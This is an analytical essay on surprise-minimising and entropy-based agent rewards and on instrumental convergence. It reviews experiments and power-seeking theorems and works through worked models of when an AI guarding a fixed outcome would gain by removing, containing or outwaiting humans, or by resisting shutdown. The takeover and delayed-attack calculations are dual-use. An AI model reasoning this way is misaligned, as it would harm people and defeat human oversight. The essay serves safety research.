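Berseth and colleagues also chose a state for an agent to preserve by filling its record with copies of a particular Tetris board before play began. The agent then worked to reproduce that pattern, which in one test was a chequerboard. The same reward can therefore lead an agent to make whatever it encounters more orderly or to pursue an outcome that someone else picked.

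### The dark-room problem

An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can find a dark, empty room and stay there, which is easier than controlling its surroundings. Researchers first raised this "dark-room problem" as an objection to a theory of the brain, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle. The principle holds that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low, yet animals don't seek out dark rooms and starve.

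Friston and colleagues replied that evolution gives each species expectations about the states it should be in. An animal that expects to be fed would find hunger surprising, so it wouldn't stay in the dark room for long. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) notes that this reply doesn't help an artificial agent that has no such preferences. SMiRL avoids the problem only because its designers put it in environments where disruptions happen even if the agent does nothing.

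The problem is worse when the agent sees only part of its world. If its reward depends on what its camera shows, it can get as much reward by pointing the camera at a blank wall as by calming its surroundings.

### Entropy of what the agent sees, or of what it believes

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tried to avoid the dark room problem by measuring the entropy of the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. They illustrate the idea with an agent in a landscape with trees, changing weather and a goat. An agent that minimises the entropy of its next observation goes where little happens. One that minimises its uncertainty about the world looks for the goat and keeps track of it, but has no reason to stop the goat moving if its movements are predictable. An agent that minimises the entropy of the beliefs it holds over the whole episode has a reason to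 find the goat and then build a fence around it.

The agent learns a model that turns camera images and past actions into a belief, which is a probability distribution over 16 hidden variables with 16 possible values each. The model predicts how the belief will change after each action and corrects it when a new image arrives. If an object drifts out of view, the belief about its position should spread out. Objects out of view can affect the agent's behavior only if the model has learned to represent them, so a separate policy explores the world during training and is rewarded for finding situations where seven versions of the model make different predictions.

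Write q<sub>t</sub> for the belief at step t and q̄ for the average of all the beliefs in an episode of T steps. The entropy of that average has two parts:

$$H(\bar q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(q_t) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, \bar q)$$

The first part is how unsure the agent is at a typical moment, and the second is how much its beliefs move around during the episode. Rhinehart and colleagues built separate rewards from these pieces. "Certainty" penalises the first part alone. "Niche creation" penalises both and amounts to SMiRL applied to beliefs. Their main reward, IC2, penalises only the second part, with q̄ averaged over the episode so far:

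$$r_t = -\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, \bar q)$$

IC2 therefore doesn't penalize uncertainty itself, which the researchers intended as a way to encourage exploration. In principle, a belief that stayed equally vague throughout would earn the maximum reward of zero, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will explore. The researchers also tested a reward for information gain, which measures how much each new image sharpens the model's predicted belief.

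The experiments used three kinds of world. In TwoRoom, one room is empty and particles bounce around the other. The agent can use a "tag" action to permanently stop any particle within reach. The small version has 25 cells and two particles, and the large one has 225 cells and five particles. In a three-dimensional room, the agent can tag a bouncing box or pin it against a wall. In an arena from the video game Doom, monsters close in on an agent that can turn left, turn right or shoot.

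The researchers trained every method three times and ran 50 test episodes after each training run. The table gives each method's average over its 150 episodes. Empowerment is an alternative objective that rewards influence over future observations. The expert had information about the world that the other agents lacked.

| Reward | Particles stopped, small TwoRoom | Particles in view, small TwoRoom | Particles stopped, large TwoRoom | Time box held | Time box in view | Monsters killed |
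|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 66% | 58% | 73% | 67% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 92% | 94% | 67% | 84% | 88% | 0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 46% | 0% | 39% | 1% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 1% | 0% | 29% | 16% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% | 55% | 26% | 57% | 54% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL on camera images | 25% | 27% | 11% | 46% | 20% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 46% | 0% | 49% | 22% | 16.2 |
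| Random actions | 61% | 28% | 27% | 54% | 16% | 14.2 |
| Expert | 98% | 91% | 89% | 95% | 96% | 28.0 |

The row for random actions is the baseline for the others. A random agent stops 61% of the particles in the small TwoRoom, because "tag" is one of only six actions and the particles are never far away. SMiRL on camera images stopped fewer particles, held the box for less time and killed fewer monsters than random actions did. The researchers saw that it often retreated to the empty room. In the small world, the entropy of the particles' true positions was 1.52 under SMiRL, compared with 1.19 for random actions and 0.22 for IC2. An agent rewarded for low entropy can therefore raise the entropy of the world when it isn't observing it.

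Agents rewarded for information gain learned to watch things. They kept the particles and the box in view far more than they would have by chance. In Doom, they turned until a monster was close and kept the camera on it, but they killed almost none. IC2 agents approached moving things and stopped them, and in Doom they killed as many monsters as the expert.

The pattern in the goat example holds less well for the other rewards. The certainty reward should have led agents to keep track of the particles, but the agents had the particles in view only 1% of the time. The niche creation reward, the most direct measure of visitation entropy over beliefs, led agents to ignore the box and avoid the large busy room altogether. Perhaps their models lost track of objects they couldn't see. Rewarding low entropy of beliefs reliably removed the dark-room problem only when the reward also gave the agent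 some reason to seek information.

Agents rewarded for both information gain and niche creation usually pinned the box against a wall without freezing it, so it kept bouncing back and forth in a small space. The researchers suspect that a box that still moved supplied more information. In Doom, agents with the same combined reward killed nothing and kept more monsters in view than agents using any other method, perhaps because the information-gain part dominated.

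The episode's length also matters. Rhinehart and colleagues plotted the rewards step by step and found that IC2's reward fell while the agent moved to trap the box and rose again once the box was stuck. Trapping the box increases the total reward only if enough of the episode remains afterward, much as disabling the switch helps the chess robot only if enough days lie ahead.

The researchers were partly inspired by Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules and so makes their energy available for work. They concede that they treat the connection informally. Stopping a few particles would hardly change thermodynamic entropy, just as the household robot would hardly change it by locking its owner in the kitchen.

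### Catching butterflies and standing still

An agent that sees its whole world can't avoid observing any part of it, but it can still do nothing. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) built two simple grid worlds to show when this happens. In Butterflies, insects move at random and disappear when the agent catches them. In Maze, only the agent moves, and it can walk to a single exit. The agent sees a complete map in both worlds. The researchers trained each method five times.

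The entropy minimiser, which uses SMiRL's reward, caught butterflies, because a free butterfly keeps appearing in new squares and a caught one doesn't appear again. In the maze, the same kind of agent stood still, because its own movement was the only source of disorder. It resembled the AI in the previous section that could affect only its own hardware and did best by switching itself off. An entropy maximiser found the exit of the maze and, in Butterflies, avoided the insects so that they would keep flying.

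An AI that maximised thermodynamic entropy would endanger people about as much as one that minimised it. But in Butterflies, the insects' movement is the main source of the entropy being measured, so they stay free if the agent is rewarded for raising entropy and not if it is rewarded for lowering it.

Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that picks the sign for itself. Before each episode it chooses whether to minimise or maximise surprise, and it favours whichever choice has moved the entropy H furthest from what random actions produce:

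$$f = \left|\frac{H_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}}\right|$$

How the agent treated butterflies depended on how crowded the map was, although its program was the same throughout. On a 10 × 10 map, where even a random agent catches most of the butterflies, it settled on maximising entropy and avoided them. On a 32 × 32 map, it settled on minimising entropy and caught more than half. When the researchers varied the number of butterflies on the large map, the agent avoided them when they were very dense and caught nearly all of them when they were very sparse.

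These worlds suited agents rewarded for low entropy, but standard games gave mixed results. In a simplified version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the adaptive agent did about as well as an agent trained on the score. In simplified Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents trained on the score produced about as much entropy as random ones, so controlling entropy was not a way to play well. In the original Freeway, the pure entropy minimiser never scored.

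### Recent versions

Newer work has kept the moving things but changed the entropy again. Furutanpey and Dustdar reuse Butterflies and Maze to study a single reward that needs no choice of sign. They object that the adaptive agent keeps changing its own reward while it learns. Their target for an action is

$$U = I(\theta; S') - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[H(S' \mid \theta)\right],$$

where S′ is the next state and θ stands for the rules by which the world changes. The first term is the information the agent expects to gain about those rules. The second is the randomness that would remain even if it knew them, and λ sets how heavily that counts. A fair coin scores badly on both terms, since its tosses are random and teach the agent nothing once it knows the coin is fair. An unfamiliar clock is worth watching until the agent has learned how it works.

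With this reward, the agent should explore first and then, when it has nothing left to learn, prefer actions with predictable results. Furutanpey and Dustdar present their work mainly as theory, use the two grid worlds as a check, and leave detailed comparison with other methods for later. If the theory holds for richer worlds, such an agent would have a reason to leave a creature alone while studying it, but would lose that reason once it had nothing left to learn about the creature.

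*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) describes an agent that minimises the entropy of its own actions. The agent receives an ordinary task reward and a penalty for actions that are hard to predict from the states it has encountered. Because the penalty depends on the actions given those states, a changing environment doesn't in itself increase it, as long as the agent responds in a regular way. Such an agent has much less reason to interfere with whatever moves around it, which makes this the mildest of the low-entropy goals.

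### When the moving things are people

In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) trained a controller to set hourly electricity prices for simulated office workers, who shift their consumption to save money. The controller's main task was to lower the building's energy bill, but the researchers also added SMiRL's reward with a weight of 0.12. The state was the workers' consumption in each hour of the day, so low surprise meant that they used energy in much the same way from one day to the next.

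With the combined reward, consumption became steadier, and the controller reached its best results after about 50,000 steps instead of 110,000. When SMiRL's weight was 0.25 or more, the controller did worse than without SMiRL, probably because it explored too little. The controller also learned to concentrate the workers' consumption in the hours just before the expensive period. This didn't affect the building's bill, but Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that it would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same.

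The controller could act only through prices, and it made people predictable by giving them a routine, which seems much kinder than tagging or shooting. The IC2 agent in Doom could shoot or turn, and the one in TwoRoom could stop a particle permanently without a penalty. Because the designers chose these actions, the experiments don't show which method an agent would prefer if it could trade with, confine or kill the same creature.

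Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if several robots with this kind of reward shared a space, they would probably learn to trap or disable each other, because each would be a source of uncertainty for the others. They add that an agent placed around living things without safeguards might learn to "trap or destroy them", unless it estimated that cooperation would reduce its future uncertainty more.

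That exception is untested. The particles and butterflies follow simple rules of movement, and the monsters attack. Nothing in these worlds can repair the agent, make and keep an agreement to stay out of its way, or plan to switch it off. A person can do all of these things, and keeping alive someone who reliably maintains a machine may reduce the machine's uncertainty more than killing them would.

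The agents also had only a very short future in which to keep entropy low. Rhinehart and colleagues' longest episodes lasted 500 steps, and the agent began each one with no record of what was normal. Berseth and colleagues describe minimising surprise over much longer periods as an open problem.

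## Holding the far future to one fixed outcome

The box in Rhinehart and colleagues' experiments had to stay trapped only until the episode ended. A monument that has to stand for a billion years faces much smaller risks, but for far longer. If the chance that someone will demolish it is one in a million each year, someone almost certainly will within that time. Whether this gives an AI a reason to remove people depends on how its goal weighs outcomes at different times and on how secure the AI expects to become.

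### Four ways to write the goal

An instruction to keep the monument standing in the far future could become at least four different utility functions.

The simplest scoring rule gives 1 if the monument is standing on a chosen date and 0 if it isn't, so its condition before that date doesn't affect the score. The AI could let the monument crumble, keep some stone and a few machines in storage, and rebuild it in the final year. It would have to protect its ability to rebuild, so someone who could destroy the machines would matter much more than a vandal with a hammer.

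A stricter version gives 1 only if the monument stands at every moment from some date onwards. A single lapse after that date, however late, makes the score 0. Tegmark noted that arrangements of particles typically don't last and that physics may have no final moment, so the AI might have to keep repairing the monument forever. If the AI concluded that the monument would eventually fall whatever it did, every plan would score 0 and it would have no reason to prefer one to another.

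The AI could instead earn a reward for each year the monument stands, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. It would then lose only the rewards for the years when the monument is not standing, and rewards in the distant future may add very little to the total.

Finally, the utility function could score whole histories, including everything that happens on the way to the result. It could give 1 to histories in which the monument stands and the AI has killed nobody, and 0 to all others. This form is so flexible that we can predict almost nothing from it alone. Even an AI that acted at random would maximise a function that gave 1 only to the history it produced. We can predict what an AI will do to people only if we know which features of a history it values. Bushnaq notes in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function,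 but that the description becomes enormously long once the function specifies entire histories of the universe.

### Disturbances that can plan

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* offers a way to describe holding an outcome in place without utility functions. Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target arrangements from a much wider range of starting points, the "basin of attraction", and keeps doing so when something disturbs it.

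Suppose we seal a team of builders in a large chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone takes down a few of the walls they have built, the builders put them back up and still finish the house. Billiard balls in motion don't correct for a disturbance like this, so if we move one of them, they all come to rest somewhere else.

A ball in a valley is a weak optimising system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, but a barrier on the slope will stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. But the robot also adds new weaknesses, because someone can cut its wires or change a few bits in its memory so that it carries the ball to the top instead.

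Storms and meteorites rarely hit exactly those bits, but a person who wants the ball at the top will look for them. People also learn from failed attempts and adapt to defences, which storms don't do. Other planners are therefore unusual disturbances, because they can do decisive damage with very little force. But the builders in the chamber are planners too. Without them nobody would repair the walls, and people who were fond of the monument would make it safer.

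Flint accepts that no such system lasts forever, because its power source runs down and its parts decay. One of his solutions is to ask only whether the system moves toward its target until some time T. For an AI whose goal is set for a particular date, the danger from people is the chance that they push the system out of its basin of attraction before T. Chipping the monument doesn't add to that danger if the AI can still restore it.

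### When removing people would pay

Some invented numbers show how the length of time affects the AI's choice. Suppose people can permanently undo the outcome with probability h, one in a million, each year, and nothing else threatens it. If the AI leaves them alone, the outcome survives N years with probability

$$(1-h)^N \approx e^{-hN}.$$

The AI could also try to remove everyone at the start. The attempt fails with probability q = 0.1, in which case people shut the AI down for good and it loses everything. If the attempt succeeds, the outcome is safe.

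Over 1,000 years, leaving people alone gives the AI a 99.9% chance of success, compared with 90% for removing them. The two are equal at about 105,000 years. Over a billion years, leaving people alone gives a chance of about 10<sup>−434</sup>. In general, removal pays when

$$hN > -\ln(1-q),$$

and for small q the right-hand side is roughly q. The AI is therefore comparing the total risk from people over its whole horizon with the one-off risk of attacking them.

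If the AI earns 1 for each year the outcome holds, with discount factor γ, removal pays when

$$\gamma > \frac{q}{q + (1-q)h},$$

which is about 0.999991 with these numbers. An AI that patient gives half weight to a reward 77,000 years away. An AI that discounted by 1% a year would leave people alone unless they threatened the outcome with a probability of more than about 0.1% each year.

| What the AI scores | Score for leaving people alone | Score for trying to remove them | When removal pays |
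|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome on one date, N years away | (1 − h)<sup>N</sup> | 1 − q | N above about 105,000 |
| The outcome holding for ever | 0 | 1 − q | Always, if nothing else threatens the outcome |
| Each year the outcome holds, discounted | 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h)) | (1 − q) / (1 − γ) | γ above about 0.999991 |

Adding a discount factor to the dated goal doesn't change which plan the AI prefers. The AI gets its only reward in year N, so discounting multiplies the score of both plans by γ<sup>N</sup>. Bostrom makes a related point about expansion through space. An AI that discounts future resources exponentially also discounts the future effort of acquiring them, so it never reaches a time when further expansion stops being worthwhile.

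Natural dangers also affect the goals differently. Suppose meteorites or decay might end the outcome in any given year, whether or not people are around. For the dated goal, this danger cancels out, as discounting does. For the yearly reward, it works like extra discounting, and if it exceeds about nine in a million a year, removing people doesn't raise the expected score even of an AI that doesn't discount. For the goal of holding the outcome for ever, any constant danger makes the score zero whether or not the AI attacks, so it has no reason to attack.

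In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) works through a similar choice. A machine earns one unit of reward per step, faces a fixed chance of shutdown at each step, and can take control permanently by accepting a one-off penalty. With a 1% chance of shutdown and a discount factor of 0.99, obedience is worth 50.25 units and control is worth 99 minus the penalty, so the machine would accept a penalty of up to 48.75. A machine with a discount factor of 0.5 wouldn't take control even with no penalty and a 50% chance of shutdown, because it would lose a step's reward by taking control.

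Takeover always succeeds in this model, which makes it attractive to much less patient machines. With a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown and no penalty for takeover, the threshold is a discount factor of about 0.999, or a horizon of around a thousand steps. If takeover instead carries a 10% chance of losing everything, the horizon must be more than a hundred thousand steps. A fixed penalty becomes trivial over a long enough future, but the chance of failure still matters because a longer future gives the machine more to lose.

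Saklakov also argues that if people realised the machine would gain by attacking, they would do better to shut it down first, so peace would be unstable. In the monument example, h therefore depends partly on what people believe about the AI. If they grew suspicious and h rose to one in a thousand, removing them would benefit the AI after about 105 years.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, gives a reason for optimism about AIs that might beat humanity but couldn't be sure of it. Poor odds make an attack less likely to succeed and also less tempting relative to cooperation. In the example, raising q to 0.5 moves the break-even point to about 693,000 years. But if the AI had to preserve the monument for a billion years and h stayed constant, it would attack even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, because the monument would have almost no chance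 of surviving if the AI left people alone. Shulman's argument therefore works only if cooperation gives the AI a reasonable chance of getting what it wants.

### If the AI becomes harder to stop

The danger at very long horizons comes mainly from assuming that h never changes. People a million years from now are unlikely to have the same chance as people today of defeating an AI that has spent all that time building defences.

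Suppose h starts at one in a million and halves every century. The total risk from people, even over an endless future, is then about

$$10^{-6} \times \frac{100}{\ln 2} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-4}.$$

The AI has a 99.986% chance of keeping its outcome for ever without attacking anyone, so an attack with a 10% chance of failure is never worthwhile, however far ahead the AI plans. Over a billion years, a much slower decline in h would also be enough. If h fell to a half of its starting value after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on, the total risk over that period would still be only about 0.0016.

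But an AI that gets better at defending itself will probably get better at attacking too. Saklakov mentions in a footnote that an AI might gain by delaying a confrontation if its chance of winning rose over time. Even if h stays at one in a million, the AI loses only a tenth of a percentage point by waiting 1,000 years, and if q falls from 10% to 1% in that time, it gains about nine percentage points.

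The result is less reassuring when both changes are combined. If h halves every century and q falls to a tenth of its value every century, after about 400 years attacking people is less risky for the AI than leaving them alone. By year 500, removing them would raise its chance of success by about three or four in a million. An AI that got almost any other benefit from people would ignore so small a gain, but one that cared only about the outcome would attack. People could therefore infer little about its later behaviour from several centuries of peace, as with Bostrom's AI that calculates pi and cooperates only while that helps.

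### Alternatives to removal

Containing people may serve the AI better than attacking or ignoring them. It could guard its machines closely and stop anyone from building weapons that might destroy them. Suppose containment has a 1% chance of failing at the start, in which case the AI loses everything, and otherwise reduces h to one in a hundred million. If the date is less than about 10,000 years away, the AI does best to leave people alone. For later dates, containment is best up to about 9.5 million years, and removing people is best after that. If containment grew more secure over time, removal might never become the best choice.

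An agreement could be better still, since it might reduce h without the risk of a fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* calls a conflict costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome, and examines why rational agents would end up in one. An attack with a 90% chance of success seems a poor choice if people would accept a deal that gave the AI a 95% chance. But an AI growing steadily stronger may be unable to convince people that it will keep its word later, so they might refuse the deal even though both sides would have been better off with it.

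A long horizon can also protect people. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that nobody can punish or escape and that wants zinc, which people produce. If it takes everything, it gets a large amount S now but only a small amount s in each later period, because people have lost the means or the will to produce more. If it takes a moderate share T each time, production continues. With δ as the AI's discount factor, it prefers the moderate share when

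$$\delta(S - s) \ge S - T.$$

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 1, any δ above about 0.44 is enough. In this model the impatient AI does more harm. Thompson therefore warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safeguard, could backfire.

Thompson's argument and the monument example lead to opposite conclusions about patience because they rest on different assumptions about people. Thompson assumes that people produce something valuable and can't hurt the AI, while the people in the monument example contribute nothing and can ruin the AI's plans. Real people could both help the AI and ruin its plans, so a longer horizon makes both the help and the risk matter more.

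The most important help people give an AI might be keeping it running. In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, Neyer (2022) argues that looking after others may be the safest course for an AI whose parts can break. Neyer describes himself as an amateur in the field, but he had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, where he found it very hard to get a robot even to reseat optical cables reliably. An AI also relies on power stations, chip factories and trade routes that it may not fully understand, and damaging any of them could be fatal to it.

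We can add this to the example by supposing that, without people to maintain it, the AI breaks down beyond repair with probability m each year. For the dated goal, removal then pays only if

$$(h - m)N > -\ln(1-q).$$

If the AI is more likely to break down alone than people are to stop it, removal doesn't pay at any horizon.

Two people who replied to Neyer questioned how long m would stay high. Richard Ngo thought Neyer's argument worked against killing people suddenly, but not against gradually automating away their jobs and power. Donald Hobson expected the AI to build self-replicating machines in secret, however slowly, and to want people dead once it no longer needed them. He thought the AI would become almost indestructible in much less than a million years, a short delay on a cosmic timescale. These replies are persuasive about the very long run, since nothing we know of prevents machines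 from repairing each other, but they don't show that an AI would be able to manage without people soon.

### Outcomes that need no help

Some fixed outcomes require no action from the AI. Suppose its goal is for the monument to be dust in a billion years. Wind and rain will almost certainly wear it away by then, even if people spend a few thousand years restoring it. People are not an obstacle to this goal, because the AI's chance of success is very close to 1 if it leaves them alone, and attacking them can only reduce that chance.

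The universe's tendency towards equilibrium is similar. Flint points out that the vast majority of possible arrangements of matter are at or near maximum entropy, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. He therefore considers the universe at most an extremely weak optimising system. A disturbance can hardly push things out of a target that includes nearly every arrangement, which is another reason an AI that wanted only heat death could just wait.

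People pose a greater risk to the AI's goal when its target is an unusual arrangement that wouldn't arise or last without constant work. The extreme case is a goal Tegmark describes, which specifies a place for every particle in the universe. A monument takes up a small piece of land, and people can live around it. But if the AI has to place every particle, including those in human bodies, people can survive past the chosen date only if the specified arrangement includes them. If it doesn't, their survival past that date would mean the AI had failed, even if they never interfered with its work.

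### Why the AI might never be finished

An AI might keep working even after it achieves a fixed outcome. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Then it can check again in case it made a mistake, and build better instruments for a third check. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but if the AI values only that probability and nothing else offers a larger gain, it keeps checking and acquiring resources to do so.

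Protecting an outcome is also an open-ended goal, as with the AI that could always use another star to keep its button pressed. This is true even if the goal concerns only one place. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos, both to calculate better plans for the planet and to defend it.

Suppose the AI with the falling hazard has a remaining risk of 1.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, and each doubling of its resources halves that risk. After k doublings its chance of success is

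$$1 - \frac{1.4 \times 10^{-4}}{2^k}.$$

Ten doublings reduce the risk to about one in seven million, and thirty reduce it to about one in seven trillion. No number of doublings brings it to zero. An AI that also cared about saving effort would stop early, when the next gain was no longer worth the effort. If the AI cares only about the outcome, its only reason to save resources is to use them for that same outcome in another way.

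But expansion may itself become dangerous. More machines have more parts that can fail, and Neyer suggests an AI might fear that a copy of itself would become a competitor. Ngo replied that he would trust his own copies far more than the rest of the world, even if he didn't trust them fully. Even a small doubt would limit the AI's expansion. If each doubling also added a one-in-a-billion risk of a disastrous fault or a disloyal copy, the AI would stop when the next doubling removed less risk than it added. With the figures above, that happens after 17 doublings, when the AI is using about 130,000 times its original resources.

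## Whether most goals favour gaining power: the theorems and their critics

The AI that kept doubling its resources to protect a monument did so because its particular goal rewarded it. Instrumental convergence is a claim about goals in general, and examples can't settle it, because anyone can invent a goal that doesn't reward gaining power. Computer scientists and philosophers have therefore looked for proofs. Most imagine an AI with a randomly drawn goal and work out how often it would choose power over the alternatives.

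### Counting goals at a junction

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether the expectation that machines will seek power has a mathematical basis or comes from imagining machines as people. They used the standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probability of every possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy maximises the discounted total of those numbers. Turner and colleagues kept the states and actions fixed and varied the rewards.

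Imagine a robot at a junction with three options. It can press a button that shuts it down for good, go left into a storeroom with two places to stand, or go right into a hall with three. Each door locks behind the robot. Inside either room, it can stay where it is or move to any other place in that room in one step.

Let V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) be the most reward, discounted by γ, that an agent with reward function R can expect from state s onwards. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

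$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's present state, which it can no longer influence, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. Power in this sense is how well an agent could expect to do from a given state if its goal were still unknown.

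Suppose each place's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the robot gets that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the storeroom it can settle at the better of two places, for an average of 2/3, and in the hall at the best of three, for an average of 3/4.

These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If the only possible reward function rewarded only being shut down, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by relabelling. Any six different rewards can be assigned to the six places in 720 orders. A patient robot heads for the highest reward, which is at the shutdown state in 120 of these orders, at a place in the storeroom in 240 and at a place in the hall in 360.

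The general proof uses swaps, so it doesn't need to count every order. If an order gives shutdown a higher reward than anywhere in the hall, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one place in the hall, the same place each time, produces an order that favours the hall. Each order that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours the hall, so the first kind can never outnumber the second. Strictly more orders favour the hall because those with the top reward at one of its other two places have no partner.

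| Branch | Places to end up | Power | Share of orders in which a patient robot chooses it | Share if only the next step counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 1/2 | 17% | 33% |
| Storeroom | 2 | 2/3 | 33% | 33% |
| Hall | 3 | 3/4 | 50% | 33% |

The last column shows how much the results depend on the robot's time horizon. A robot that cares only about its next step compares three states, shutdown and the first place inside each door, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward.

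Turner and colleagues prove a result about agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. If such an agent can reach several states where it could stay forever, then under most relabellings of its reward function it does best by not ending up in any given one of them. Shutdown is one such state, and because the agent can't leave it, the agent has to avoid shutdown to reach the others. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost ends in a single "game over" state, while a player who avoids the ghost still has thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

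Keeping options open can sometimes prevent harm. Turner and colleagues consider a robot in a room with a vase, and their results suggest that most reward functions would discourage it from breaking the vase straight away, because it couldn't undo the damage. Gaining power also isn't always better for most goals. A state can have high average value across goals because a few do extremely well there, even though most would do slightly better elsewhere.

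Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents. They haven't proved this, and they concede that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

### Clumsy agents and trained agents

Few real agents are optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to any decision-maker whose target someone could change by adjusting its settings. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents this extension as the step from optimal policies to the learned policies of real systems.

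The junction example shows why the extension is plausible. Suppose a clumsy robot heads for the best place 70% of the time and otherwise picks a branch at random. Over all 720 orders, it shuts down about 22% of the time and enters the hall 45% of the time. The preference for the hall is weaker than before but remains, because swapping the rewards of two places still changes where the robot tends to go. The argument fails for a robot that walks to the off button whatever the rewards are, because swapping them doesn't change where it goes.

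For a toy environment, Turner and Tadepalli also raise the proven minimum share of relabellings that favour avoiding shutdown, from half in the earlier proof to three quarters. The tendency should be stronger in richer environments, and they suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would favour immediate death in Pac-Man.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns a goal from this set and then faces a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that it is likely to carry on.

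Suppose the robot has trained only in the storeroom. The goals that fit its training all agree about the two places there, but they may rank the button and the three places in the hall in any order. The button comes first in only a quarter of these orders, so in the other three quarters the robot would choose the hall over the button. If its trainers had also rewarded it for pressing the button, fewer of the goals that fit its training would favour the hall.

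*The Veto Variable* (2026) draws on these theorems but leaves open whether today's most advanced AI systems represent shutdown as a loss. It also notes that Turner himself has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these results to them.

### From useful to catastrophic

The main objections are to what the theorems imply about people, not to the mathematics. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about AI often run together:

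- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a state may seek power without wiping out its rivals, since it may place at least a modest value on the lives of people elsewhere.

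These comparisons are less reassuring about an AI that cares only about entropy or a monument, because it has no other values to restrain it. But even that AI has to weigh the resources it would use and the risks it would take to seize power, so Catastrophic Goal Pursuit still needs a separate argument.

Thorstad doubts that Turner and colleagues supply one. Their clearest result is about resisting shutdown. An AI that wanted to save the whales or help humanity would also do better by staying switched on, so resisting shutdown tells us little about what it would do to people. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) infers that an AI that accepts shutdown isn't seeking power, because one that seeks power will avoid shutdown. That is a useful test for safety, but it doesn't follow that every AI that resists shutdown wants power over people.

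Thorstad also objects that the threat in the theorems looks too easy to remove. One could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move around in Dreamland but never leave. If the robot's button leads to a Dreamland with 100 states, there are now 105 places to end up, and Dreamland contains the best one in 95% of the relabellings. Most agents would therefore go there willingly, by the same counting that predicted resistance to shutdown.

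Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then a simple trick would solve the problem. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it gives up the method of counting states. If a hundred dull states can count as one, we can no longer infer much from shutdown being a single state.

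For goals about the outside world, the reply seems right to me about the monument. The AI's position in Dreamland doesn't affect its control over the monument, so the number of states there is irrelevant.

An AI that wanted to protect the monument would lose its influence in Dreamland just as surely as if someone switched it off. The counting argument can therefore still work if we count only the differences that a goal might be about. But someone then has to decide, before counting, which kinds of goal an AI might have, and the theorems were meant to make that unnecessary.

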